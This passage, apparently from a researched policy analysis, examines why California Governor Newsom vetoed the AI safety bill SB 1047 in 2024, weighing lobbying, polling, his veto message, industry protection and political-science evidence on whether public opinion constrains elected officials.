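- Organisations do not have to say which officials their lobbyists met. The lists of bills do not show whether a client was for or against each one.

Some opponents claimed credit for the veto. In October 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce told members that it had "helped secure" the veto (CalChamber, 2024), and by April 2025 it listed "Secured veto" among its victories (CalChamber, 2025). Business groups have to show members what their fees pay for, so these claims are weak evidence of why Newsom made his decision. Martin Casado, an a16z partner who had campaigned hard against the bill, said in December 2024 that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation (Fortune, 2024).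 He acknowledged that as an investor he was biased.

### Polls as campaign material

Supporters began publicising polls in the spring and timed later ones to coincide with the next decision on the bill. The AI Policy Institute polled voters on Anthropic's proposed changes while the Assembly Appropriations Committee still had the bill, and when the bill was before Newsom, YouGov asked whether he should sign it.

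The 77 percent figure from David Binder Research spread furthest. By the summer, Transformer was reporting that 77 percent of Californians supported SB 1047, without mentioning the one-sided wording or who had paid for the poll.

The California Chamber of Commerce aimed its poll at the Capitol, where many people read Politico's California newsletter. The newsletter reported the Chamber's result alongside the AI Policy Institute's finding of 70 percent support. Legislators who had no time to compare the questions would have seen opposite results from two interested groups, and might reasonably have ignored both. That would have suited the Chamber better than the bill's supporters, because only the supporters' case depended on public opinion.

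Opponents mostly appealed to Newsom by arguing about jobs, investment and California's position in the industry. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, predicted a veto because Newsom saw technology as "a crown jewel of California's economy". Supporters could reply with polls, but Newsom could not learn from a favourable poll how much a veto would hurt him politically.

### Does the theory of concentrated opposition fit?

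Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that investors had activated a network of AI companies and produced a campaign out of proportion to public opinion. Political scientists have a general explanation for this pattern. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, argues that people with a shared interest often fail to act on it because each would benefit whether or not they helped. If a policy is worth *V* to a whole group and one member receives a fraction *F* of that, the member gains by paying for the campaign alone only if *F* × *V* is greater than its cost, *C*.

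*F* is tiny for a member of the public. If SB 1047 had been worth $1 billion to California's 39 million residents, the average share would have been about $26, less than the cost of an afternoon of lobbying. A company that expected the bill to cost it $1 million would have reason to spend $28,000 on a lobbying firm, even if no other company contributed and the firm had only a small chance of success.

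James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, developed the idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many:

| | Benefits for a few | Benefits for many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs for a few** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Costs for many** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

SB 1047 belongs in the top right-hand box because a handful of developers would have paid for the tests and audits, while everyone would have benefited from the reduction in risk. Wilson argued that such laws pass when a skilled "policy entrepreneur" rallies a public that would otherwise stay silent, often by using a scandal or a crisis. The United States, for example, passed strict rules on car safety and pollution in the 1960s and 1970s despite opposition from the industries concerned.

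Wiener fits that description well. He had learned about AI risk at informal discussions in San Francisco, according to a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, and he carried a bill that few voters had asked for. However, he had no AI disaster to point to. The Prospect's reporting and the employees' letters raised doubts about the companies' conduct, but they did not show harm comparable to road deaths or smog over Los Angeles.

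The theory explains some of the opposition. Olson observed that many lobbies survive because their members join for other services, and lobbying is a by-product. The California Chamber of Commerce already had staff and lobbyists in Sacramento, so working on one more bill took few extra resources.

The theory fits a16z and Y Combinator less well. They campaigned harder than most of the companies the bill would have regulated, although few of the startups they funded could have spent $100 million on a single model. Both had stakes in OpenAI, so they would have borne some of the direct cost. They may also have feared losing open models or facing stricter laws later. Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, had warned in June that other states would copy California. These harms were indirect and uncertain, so the opposition was wider than a count of regulated companies would predict.

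Unlike the unorganised public in Olson's model, the bill's supporters had three sponsors with paid staff, as well as unions and celebrities. Olson's reasoning can account for this, because he allowed that a group can succeed if one member cares enough to pay the whole cost. Large donors played a similar role for AI safety, although they acted more from conviction than from material interest. Anthropic's letter and Musk's endorsement also broke the unity that the theory would predict among companies facing the costs.

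The bill's supporters were organised well enough to win large majorities in both houses, though they had to accept the August amendments. That result counts against any version of the theory in which well-funded industries always defeat the public interest. The opponents then needed to persuade only Newsom. On Wilson's account, this could favour them because public pressure is harder to sustain after the open debate ends, while lobbyists who already know the governor can still reach him. But California's disclosure rules do not reveal who met whom, so outsiders cannot compare the two sides' access to Newsom in the three weeks he had the bill.

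## The governor's reasons and the rival explanations

Newsom gave his reasons in a veto message of about 700 words, which the California State Senate printed in full. He objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size rather than the danger they posed. He did not claim that advanced AI was safe or that California should leave its regulation to Congress.

### What the veto message argued

Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, and that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

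The bill's text partly supports the governor's argument. No state agency could have lowered the bill's $100 million training-cost threshold, so a new model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside the law, however dangerous it proved, unless the legislature amended the act. A specialised model for designing viruses might cost far less to train than a general-purpose chatbot.

A gap in a law's coverage is usually a reason to extend the law, and is a reason to reject it only if partial coverage is worse than none. Newsom argued that it would be, because the law would create a false sense of security, but he cited no evidence for this. Lowering the threshold, the simplest way to close the gap, would also have brought in the startups and universities that the bill's opponents said they wanted to protect.

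Newsom's other main objection was that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Regulating by use makes sense for software that screens job applicants or recommends medical treatment, because the danger there depends on the task.

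Regulating AI by how it is used fits the harms in SB 1047 less well. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon uses the same product as a student writing an essay, and the developer cannot know in advance how a given person will use it. The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, uses both methods, with strict rules for high-risk uses and separate duties for general-purpose models above a computing threshold. Newsom was right that some of SB 1047's duties, such as the annual audit, would have applied to every covered model, even one that passed all its safety tests.

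He sided with the bill's supporters on two points. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which answered critics who called the risks theoretical. He also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, whereas OpenAI and Representative Zoe Lofgren had argued that the matter belonged to the federal government.

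The governor said any such law should be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He pointed to work by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was writing guidance on national security risks, and to risk analyses by his own agencies. He did not say what findings would justify a law. SB 1047 would itself have produced some of this evidence by requiring developers to test their models and record the results.

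Newsom was more specific about what he would accept in other veto messages from the same weeks. When he vetoed SB 1022, a civil rights bill, on the same day as SB 1047, he objected to a seven-year deadline for filing certain complaints and invited the legislature to send the bill back with a shorter one. He rejected SB 892, on the state's purchases of AI systems, partly because the budget had no money for it. In his SB 1047 message, he did not mention cost, although the bill would have created a state board, and he did not propose an amendment that would have won his signature.

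### What Newsom had said before

Newsom had sounded doubtful for months. When reporters asked him about the bill in May, he said lawmakers had to balance calls for regulation against the danger of overdoing it, according to CalMatters. In August the state signed an agreement to work with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

Newsom said the most about the bill on 17 September at Dreamforce, a San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce. On stage with its chief executive, Marc Benioff, he said he wanted rules that supported "risk taking, but not recklessness". TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) reported that he worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones and couldn't "solve for everything".

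He also spoke about the state's economy. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), and he described some of the other AI bills before him as "more surgical". He seemed to think people had exaggerated how quickly SB 1047 would disrupt the industry. He was more concerned about what several wrong bills might do to the state's position over a few years.

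Newsom was addressing a business technology conference, so he may have chosen his emphasis to suit the audience. He told the Los Angeles Times around then that he was undecided. The newspaper's *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) described him backstage at an AI conference, listening to two leaders in the field argue over whether he should sign. He said the bill had "created its own weather system", and that the outcome on bills like this could depend on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were.

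Newsom stressed California's lead in AI and the difference between proven and speculative risks in both his Dreamforce remarks and his veto message. At Dreamforce he also singled out openly available models, which gave the opponents their best argument, but he did not mention them in the message. In the message he objected to using size as the trigger, an objection that does not appear in the published reports of his Dreamforce remarks.

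### What he announced with the veto

On the day he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced an expert group to help the state write "workable guardrails". The press release, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024), named three leaders: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group delivered its final report in June 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025).

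Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, writing in Fortune that it would harm American innovation, and her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. The startup's investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against the bill. Li's appointment gave the bill's supporters a reason to doubt that the group would be neutral, although neither of the other two leaders was known for campaigning against the bill.

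The release also said that Newsom had signed 17 AI bills in the previous 30 days, though it lists 18. Ten of the 18 deal with fake or altered images, voices and video, including sexual deepfakes and election advertising. Others require developers to publish information about their training data or set rules for AI in health insurance decisions.

The bill closest to SB 1047 was SB 896, which Newsom signed that day. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. The office was already studying the energy sector with frontier AI companies, and Newsom told it to cover water the following year and communications after that. These measures made the state responsible for studying catastrophic risk but did not require any developer to test a model or adopt safeguards.

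### Replies to the message

Wiener replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office. He accused Newsom of arguing that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". This describes the veto message fairly, but the two complaints do not contradict each other. A law could cover a small model used in a dangerous setting and leave out a large one used for routine tasks. But Newsom did not say how such a law would identify a dangerous model before anyone had tested it.

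Wiener also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill was not based on empirical evidence, because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. This reply is weaker, since expert support is a good reason to take a risk seriously but is not a measurement of what AI models can do.

The bill's three sponsors also issued statements. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the power of the technology industry and said the veto exposed a gap between the public interest and policy. Consumer Watchdog complained in *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* that Newsom had advertised the AI bills he signed while saying little about the technology bills he rejected.

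Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, thought the August amendments had already made the bill mostly symbolic. He still regretted the veto because it signaled to companies that probably no one would make them repair the damage they caused, according to KQED's *California Blinks*. Lofgren welcomed Newsom's emphasis on empirical data but repeated that regulation belonged at the federal level, which was not what Newsom had written. The AI researcher Andrew Ng welcomed the veto more directly, beginning his newsletter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, with "We won!"

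### How often Newsom vetoes bills

A simple explanation for the veto is that Newsom rejects many bills and this was one of them. This depends mainly on whether he vetoed bills often enough overall to make the decision unremarkable. In 2024 the legislature sent him 1,206 bills, the most in his six years in office. He signed 1,017 and vetoed 189, according to *Some Stats on 2024 Gubernatorial Bill Actions* (Micheli, 2024). CalMatters gives his veto rates for earlier years, and Capitol Weekly has the 2025 figures.

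| Year | Bills vetoed | Share of bills sent to him |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | under 8% |
| 2022 | – | about 15% |
| 2023 | 156 | 15% |
| 2024 | 189 | 15.7% |
| 2025 | 123 | 13.4% |

The governor's veto rate was somewhat higher for bills that, like SB 1047, he considered after the legislature adjourned on 31 August. He vetoed about 18 percent of them.

Many of those vetoes were for reasons that do not apply to SB 1047. Newsom cited the budget in about 40 percent of them and policy problems in about 40 percent, and some messages gave both reasons. Since he vetoed 18 percent of the late bills, he rejected about 7 percent, or roughly one in 14, on policy grounds. Given the ordinary veto rate, a veto was no great surprise, but the rate does not explain why he vetoed this bill.

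The large majority in the legislature did not make the veto extraordinary, though this is a common argument. Newsom also vetoed three other bills that the Assembly passed on 28 August without a vote against. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for that day records votes of 75 to 0 for SB 892, on AI purchasing; 74 to 0 for SB 983, on alternative fuels; and 70 to 0 for SB 966, on the companies that manage prescription drug benefits.

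Wiener also wrote SB 966 and SB 961, another vetoed bill, which would have required speed warnings in new cars. Three prominent vetoes in one season could suggest a problem between him and the governor, but no one involved appears to have said so. Wiener's bills were ambitious and powerful industries opposed them, which is enough to explain the vetoes.

### Disagreement on the merits

If Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought its approach was wrong, we would expect that he gave similar reasons before the decision, that his staff tried to fix the bill, and that he later signed a law that met his objections. The record is mixed on all three.

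Newsom's general doubts were consistent. In May he warned against overdoing regulation. In September he distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and he returned to that distinction in his veto message by demanding evidence. He also signed more than a dozen narrower AI laws, which fits a real preference for regulating specific uses.

There is no sign that the governor's office tried to amend the bill. Wiener said that he first heard the governor's criticisms on the day of the veto and would have liked to hear them sooner (Korte and Gardiner, 2024, *California wants to lead on AI regulation, just not right now*). He also told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with Wiener's office while the bill was going through the legislature, although the governor had met Andreessen Horowitz, the large technology companies and several Stanford professors who opposed it.

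Wiener had an interest in making Newsom look unreasonable, and Newsom had voiced some of his doubts at Dreamforce 12 days before the veto. But by then the legislature had adjourned and nobody could change the bill. Newsom's objections about model size and where models are used seem to have been new. If they were his main concerns, his staff had nearly seven months to raise them.

Governors often stay out of negotiations until a bill reaches them, so silence alone proves little. But Newsom sometimes took part. When he vetoed a bill requiring human operators in self-driving trucks that year, he said he had offered several amendments that the bill's backers did not accept, the Los Angeles Times reported.

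The evidence from SB 53, which he signed a year later, is also mixed. He said that it struck the balance between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive (California Governor's Office, 2025), which supports the view that he objected to the content of SB 1047 and not to every law on frontier models. But SB 53 also identifies the models it covers by the computing power used to train them. He signed it even though a size threshold was what he had criticised most in 2024, so the threshold was probably not his decisive reason for the veto.

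Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave KQED a variation on this explanation. He suggested that few people in Sacramento could predict how SB 1047 would affect the industry, and that a veto may have seemed safer when so many companies called the bill dangerous. The legislature can send a governor a revised bill the year after a veto, but fixing a bad law takes a new act, which may come after companies have changed their plans. Such caution fits the evidence well because it requires only that Newsom was unsure, as he said he was.

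### Protecting an industry based in the state

Newsom's words are the best evidence that he wanted to protect California's AI companies. He began the argument of his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he had said at Dreamforce that he wanted to "maintain our dominance". Politicians who say in public that they are worried about an industry usually are, even if they also have other motives.

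His other decisions fit the same pattern, with exceptions. In 2024 he vetoed the self-driving truck bill despite pressure from the Teamsters union, having rejected a similar one the year before. He also rejected a bill that would have made companies such as Waymo report more data on collisions. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, said his favourite word was "innovation".

But Newsom also signed bills that technology companies fought. In 2024 he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children on social media, over the opposition of the trade groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. He signed a children's online privacy law in 2022 and was angry when NetChoice sued to block it. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress cited such disputes as evidence that Newsom was not too close to the industry.

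Newsom may have made these decisions because he was willing to regulate products already known to be harmful, especially to children, but reluctant to restrict the development of a new technology in which California led. That would explain why he signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047 within two weeks. It would also explain his worry about a series of wrong bills, which makes sense only if he expected the damage to be gradual.

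The state's finances gave him another reason to care. He mentioned a shortfall of $44.9 billion for the 2024–25 fiscal year in several veto messages that summer, and O'Boyle pointed out that a healthy technology sector helped pay for the state's social programmes. Newsom did not make this argument about SB 1047, so any effect of the budget on his decision is a guess.

### Lobbyists, donors and friends

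Garrison Lovely, a journalist who supported the bill, argued in the Guardian that industry influenced the veto. *Californians Want Controls on AI* (Lovely, 2024) pointed to the companies' campaign, the lobbyists with close ties to Newsom, and the donations that technology companies and their employees had made to Democrats in Congress. Showing that these changed Newsom's decision would require a record of what lobbyists told him, an account from one of his aides, or a change in his position after a particular meeting. None has become public.

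He has well-documented ties to the industry. Benioff, who interviewed him at Dreamforce, is godfather to his oldest child. Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin were guests at his 2008 wedding. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall.

These ties are weak evidence of why Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The donors gave about three years before Wiener introduced the bill, and the Los Angeles Times did not report that Benioff had asked for a veto. Musk, the most famous person in the industry to endorse the bill, had by then fallen out with Newsom, so personal relations may also have counted against the bill's supporters. But Newsom had the same friends and donors when he signed bills that other technology companies opposed.

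Timing also limits how much the campaign can explain. Newsom was cautious in May, about three months before OpenAI and Pelosi came out against the bill. The campaign might have strengthened a view he already held, or given him political cover for it.

Newsom's comment about the last person on the call is the most suggestive evidence of lobbyists' influence. If he meant it, late access to him mattered, and lobbyists he had known for years were well placed to get it. But he may have been joking about how evenly the arguments had divided people. The bill's supporters, including unions, celebrities and Anthropic, also had access to him.

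### Pelosi and national ambitions

Newsom could not run for governor again in 2026, and many people expected him to run for president one day. KQED reported that some observers wondered whether this made him reluctant to make enemies in Silicon Valley. Kousser agreed that a politician in Newsom's position thinks about how people will judge him in five or ten years, but he thought this included wanting to be on the right side of history.

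Ambition alone does not explain the veto, because it could also have led Newsom to sign the bill. Silicon Valley donors would have welcomed a veto, but 78 percent of registered voters in YouGov's national poll supported the bill's main provisions. A future candidate would choose the veto only if he expected donors to remember it after voters had forgotten. That is plausible, but no public evidence shows that Newsom made this calculation. Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee in September 2024, so Newsom's next chance to run for president might have been four or eight years away.

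Pressure from senior Democrats is easier to document, because Pelosi and eight members of Congress from California stated their opposition in public. Lovely thought that Pelosi's statement was probably the "death knell". He also reported speculation that she wanted to help her daughter Christine succeed her in Congress, because many people expected Wiener to run for the seat when Pelosi retired. Even if that were true, it would not explain why Newsom vetoed the bill.

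The Assembly passed the bill despite Pelosi's statement, and a month after the statement Newsom still said he was undecided. In his veto message, he rejected the delegation's argument that the federal government should take the lead. The Democrats' opposition made a veto easier for him within his party, but there is no evidence that he would have signed the bill without it.

The best-supported explanation is therefore that the governor was concerned for the industry and unsure whether the bill was worth the risk. There is direct evidence for this from before and during the decision, and it explains why he signed narrower laws. Lobbying probably contributed to the veto, but whether it changed the outcome cannot be determined from the public record, partly because a governor who already believed in protecting the industry would have found its lobbyists persuasive. National ambition is the explanation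 with the least evidence.

### Why the legislature did not override the veto

The Senate had passed SB 1047 with enough votes to override a veto, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed. Party loyalty would have made those six votes hard to get. Two Republicans had voted for the bill and seven Democrats had voted against it, including Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the training data law that Newsom signed that September. Nine Democrats and six Republicans had not voted. If no one who had voted no changed sides and no more Republicans joined, supporters would have needed six of those nine Democrats, and every member who had voted yes would have had to do so again, this time against the governor.

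An override faced obstacles besides a lack of votes. The Assembly passed SB 892 with 21 more votes than an override required, but the legislature did not override that veto either. CalMatters reported that California's last successful override was in 1979. Governors decide on most bills after legislators have gone home for the year, and in 2024 the two-year session expired at the end of November. Legislators also depend on the governor to sign their other bills and approve spending in their districts, which gives them a reason to avoid a fight they would probably lose.

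Legislators usually try again after a veto instead of seeking an override. Chris Micheli, a lobbyist who tracks the governor's decisions, told CalMatters that most respond by addressing the concerns in the veto message. The law firm Linklaters, in *A delicate balance*, thought an override highly unlikely and expected a revised bill. Wiener did not call for an override in his statement and said he looked forward to working with the governor's expert group in the next session.

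## When public opinion constrains elected officials

Newsom vetoed a bill that most voters supported when pollsters described it fairly, and there is little sign that the veto hurt him politically. For public opinion to constrain a politician, voters must hold a view on an issue, care enough about it to let it affect their vote, learn what the politician did, and have some way to punish him. If any of these conditions fails, the politician is largely free to follow his own judgement or someone else's. Voters did hold a view on SB 1047, though they had often formed it during the poll interview. The evidence for the other conditions is much weaker.

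### How much voters cared

Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to voters when they judge politicians, as distinct from which side they favour. A popular policy can have almost no salience.

How much voters seemed to care about AI safety depended heavily on whether pollsters mentioned it first. In a May 2024 David Binder Research poll, 86 percent of likely voters called AI safety rules an important priority for California. Respondents could call the rules important without having to rank them against anything else.

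In June and October, PPIC asked people to name the state's most important issue without suggesting any. Its published September results include no such question. In the October survey, which began eight days after the veto, 35 percent of adults named the economy, 18 percent housing costs, 12 percent homelessness, 7 percent crime, 5 percent the environment and 5 percent immigration.

PPIC's categories for the answers did not include AI. Eight percent of likely voters gave an answer outside those categories, so at most 8 percent could have named AI as the top issue. The true figure must be far lower, because the 8 percent also included anyone who named schools or health care. The list had hardly changed since June, when the leading answer drew 36 percent of adults in PPIC's survey. Anything Californians heard about SB 1047 over the summer did not make AI one of their main concerns.

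The open question can understate concern about an issue, because each person could give only one answer. Only 5 percent of adults named the environment, but 60 percent of likely voters in the same October survey said they would vote for a $10 billion climate bond. California politicians have also passed strict climate laws for decades. An issue can influence policy without being many people's first concern, if enough voters and organisations keep raising it.

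A better test of how strongly voters feel is to ask how much the outcome of a particular decision matters to them. PPIC did this in September for Proposition 36, a ballot measure to increase sentences for some theft and drug crimes. Forty-one percent of likely voters called the outcome very important, including 51 percent of those who planned to vote yes and 16 percent of those who planned to vote no. Newsom opposed the measure, and voters passed it by a wide margin. No pollster appears to have asked the same question about SB 1047, so it is unclear whether its supporters felt more strongly than its opponents.

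### Would it have changed anyone's vote?

AIPI came closest in its July poll, which asked Californians whether they would be more or less likely to vote for their state representative if the representative supported SB 1047. Thirty-eight percent said more likely, 16 percent said less likely, and 47 percent said it would make no difference.

In that survey, 59 percent supported the bill itself but only 47 percent supported legislators voting for it, and even 38 percent is probably too high. Respondents reached that question after answering twelve others about SB 1047. Voters would also weigh a candidate's party and record on housing, crime and taxes. People who have just been thinking about one bill tend to overestimate how much it would matter to them when they vote months later.

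The results by party, published by the Future of Life Institute, also suggest that few seats would have changed hands.

| If their representative supported SB 1047 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely to vote for them | 47% | 29% | 30% |
| More likely to vote against them | 11% | 15% | 25% |
| No difference | 42% | 56% | 45% |

The largest gain was among Democrats, most of whom would vote for a Democratic legislator anyway. Independents, whose votes are more often undecided, were the most likely to say it would make no difference. The gain among Republicans was 5 points, well within the margin of error for a group of that size.

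The question was also about a legislator who supported the bill, so it measured a possible reward for support, not the punishment Newsom risked by blocking it. Voters may react more strongly to a politician who takes away something they want than to one who tries to provide it, but AIPI did not ask about that.

### Did voters know about the veto?

A voter who never heard about the veto could not hold it against Newsom. No published poll measured how many Californians had heard of SB 1047 before or after the veto. In its poll, the Chamber asked only how much people had heard about AI in general, which would include any story about ChatGPT.

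The timing made it harder for news of the veto to reach voters. Newsom vetoed the bill on a Sunday, about five weeks before a presidential election. By mid-October, 84 percent of likely voters were closely following news about the presidential candidates, and they had ten state propositions to study. Newsom had also acted on more than a thousand other bills in the same session.

Politicians can worry about a decision even if few people have noticed it, because an opponent can publicise it later. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators consider how a future challenger could use a vote against them, so even opinions voters have not yet formed can affect what legislators do.

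Arnold's argument may be the best reason to think public opinion affected Newsom at all. If an AI system had helped cause a disaster in 2025, an opponent could have attacked him for vetoing safety tests, and polls suggest the attack would have worked. Newsom's conduct partly fits this concern, since he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe and announced an expert group with the veto. But he might have done both because he believed in them, and if he had feared this attack above everything else, he would have signed the bill.

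### Could voters punish him?

Voters could not punish Newsom for the veto by denying him another term as governor, because California limits governors to two terms and he was halfway through his second. Research on other governors suggests that term limits affect policy. *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), by Timothy Besley and Anne Case, compared American governors between 1950 and 1986 who could run again with those who could not. Taxes and spending changed when Democratic governors reached their final term, as one would expect if the prospect of another election had constrained them. This evidence concerns budgets, though, and term limits may affect the regulation of new technology differently.

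Voters had other ways to act against Newsom. They could have refused to support him for president, but that vote was years away and would depend on many other things. They could also have tried to recall him, as they had in 2021. That would have taken about 1.3 million signatures, and no one appears to have attempted it over SB 1047.

Supporters could instead have put a similar law on the ballot, since a governor cannot veto a law that voters pass by initiative. In September, 87 percent of likely voters told PPIC that initiatives raise important issues that the governor and legislature have not adequately addressed. But qualifying a measure required about 547,000 valid signatures, and the next general election was in November 2026. The sponsors would also have needed to pay for a campaign against companies with far more money.

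A lower approval rating would have been a milder consequence for Newsom, and his rating did fall after the veto. In the survey that PPIC finished on 9 September, 49 percent of adults and 51 percent of likely voters approved of his performance. In the October survey, 44 percent of adults and 47 percent of likely voters did.

The veto is unlikely to have caused the fall in Governor Newsom's approval, because approval of the legislature, which had passed the bill, fell by the same amount among likely voters. The figures below come from PPIC's detailed results for September and October.

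| Likely voters who approved | Newsom, September | Newsom, October | Legislature, September | Legislature, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51% | 47% | 48% | 44% |
| Democrats | 77% | 73% | 75% | 68% |
| Independents | 49% | 41% | 45% | 39% |
| Republicans | 8% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

Democrats were the bill's strongest supporters, so a backlash should have been clearest among them. Newsom lost 4 points among Democrats, and the legislature lost 7. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where the bill had drawn the most attention, each lost 5 points.

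Some of the decline may not have been real. Each survey had a margin of error of 3.7 points for likely voters, so the margin on the change between them is about 5 points. The September ratings were also the highest of 2024 for both Newsom and the legislature, which made some fall afterwards more likely whatever happened in between. A small loss caused by the veto would be hard to detect in these figures, but a large one would be visible unless something else had raised Newsom's rating at the same time.

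In a September PPIC poll, 68 percent of likely voters said that a few big interests looking out for themselves pretty much ran the state government. This finding might have worried Newsom more, because an opponent could have presented the veto as an example. But people who already believe this about every politician have little reason to single him out for one bill.

### What studies of many policies have found

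Political scientists have compared public opinion with policy in thousands of cases besides SB 1047. The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change, and recorded whether the change happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among Americans with middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile of income, and counted the powerful interest groups for and against it.

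They then estimated how much each of these predicted the outcome when the others stayed the same. On a scale where 1 would mean complete control over the outcome, the estimate was 0.76 for affluent citizens, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, which was indistinguishable from zero. Business groups had nearly twice the estimated influence of mass-membership groups such as unions. Even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time.

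However, all three predictors together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so the study does not show that the affluent or business groups decide most policies.

Critics used the same data to reach a different conclusion. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien noted that the preferences of the rich and the middle class were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.94, which makes it hard to separate their effects statistically. They therefore counted cases, and found that majorities of both groups took the same side on 1,594 proposals, or 89.6 percent, and disagreed on the other 185.

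On the 185 policies where the two groups disagreed, the rich got what they wanted 98 times (53 percent) and the middle class 87 times, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The rich did somewhat better at getting new policies adopted. Changes that only the rich wanted happened 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for changes that only the middle class wanted. Branham and colleagues also found that the policies the rich won were not consistently conservative.

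Gilens and Page disagree with their critics partly because they measured how strong support was in each group, while the critics looked only at which side the majority took. Where both groups favoured a policy, it was about 10 percentage points more likely to pass if support was higher among the rich. Gilens and Page could also reply that average citizens who win only because the rich agree with them have no influence of their own. In an account on CPS Blog, run by political scientists at the University of Michigan, Page continued to argue that the preferences of a small group of top earners were much more likely to become policy.

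Later work has tended to support the critics on income. In *The Party or the Purse?*, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) examined 49 US Senate votes between 2001 and 2015. They concluded that earlier research had overstated the influence of the affluent, and argued that it had paid too little attention to party loyalty.

For SB 1047, the dispute about income matters less than the result for interest groups. None of the polls published support by income, so there is no evidence that rich Californians disagreed with everyone else about the bill. Newsom vetoed a bill that a majority of voters supported and most of the organised industry opposed. This fits Gilens and Page's estimate for interest groups, which the comparison between rich and middle-class citizens does not undermine. But Gilens and Page studied federal policy, mostly before 2003, and nobody has shown that the same estimate holds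 for a California governor.

The critics' figures also show that policy is hard to change. Most of the proposals the two groups disagreed on failed, whichever group wanted them. The veto of SB 1047 left the law unchanged, which is the usual outcome for new proposals in American government even without a campaign against them.

### How often states do what the majority wants

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated public support in each state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. It found that state policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. On this evidence, it is not unusual for a governor to reject a popular bill.

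Lax and Phillips also found that policy responded strongly to opinion. Both findings can be true because a state may need much more than a bare majority before it acts. Medical marijuana is an example from the follow-up study by Hare and Monogan (2018), *The democratic deficit on salient issues*. In 2014 a majority of voters in every state supported it, but the states that allowed it were mostly those where support was highest, including 16 of the 18 most favourable states. Many states with less support did not allow it, even though most of their voters wanted it.

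Hare and Monogan found that states were more likely to match policy to public opinion when the majority was lopsided. If the same is true of California, the 57 to 62 percent who supported SB 1047 when a pollster described it fairly may have been too small a majority. The sponsors' figure of 77 percent was lopsided, but it came from a biased question.

Lax and Phillips found that policy matched opinion more often on issues that received more attention. Hare and Monogan tested whether the same was true over time. They chose seven questions on immigration and health, whose coverage in the New York Times rose by 26 and 35 percent between 2008 and 2014. They asked 1,000 people about each question and estimated opinion in every state by adjusting for its population. The mismatch between opinion and policy had shrunk somewhat by 2014, but with only two points in time and seven issues, they could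 not show that the extra attention caused the change.

One of the seven issues resembles SB 1047 because the regulated businesses would bear the cost. Majorities in all 50 states wanted employers to use E-Verify, a federal system for checking whether workers may legally be employed, but only 19 states required it. Business opposition is a plausible reason for the gap, but immigrants' rights groups also opposed the requirement.

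Hare and Monogan also cite research showing that public opinion has less effect on "hard" issues, which voters cannot judge without background knowledge. State laws on universal health insurance, for example, followed the preferences of political elites more than those of the public. SB 1047 was a harder issue than most because it involved computing thresholds and a duty of reasonable care.

Lax and Phillips found that interest groups had more effect on which side benefited from mismatches between policy and majority opinion than on how often they occurred. This suggests that industry opposition helps explain why the veto went in industry's favour, but does not fully explain why a majority lost. They also found that policy matched public opinion more often in states with full-time legislatures and legislative term limits. California has both, and its legislature passed the bill, so the mismatch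 arose only when the decision reached one official, the governor.

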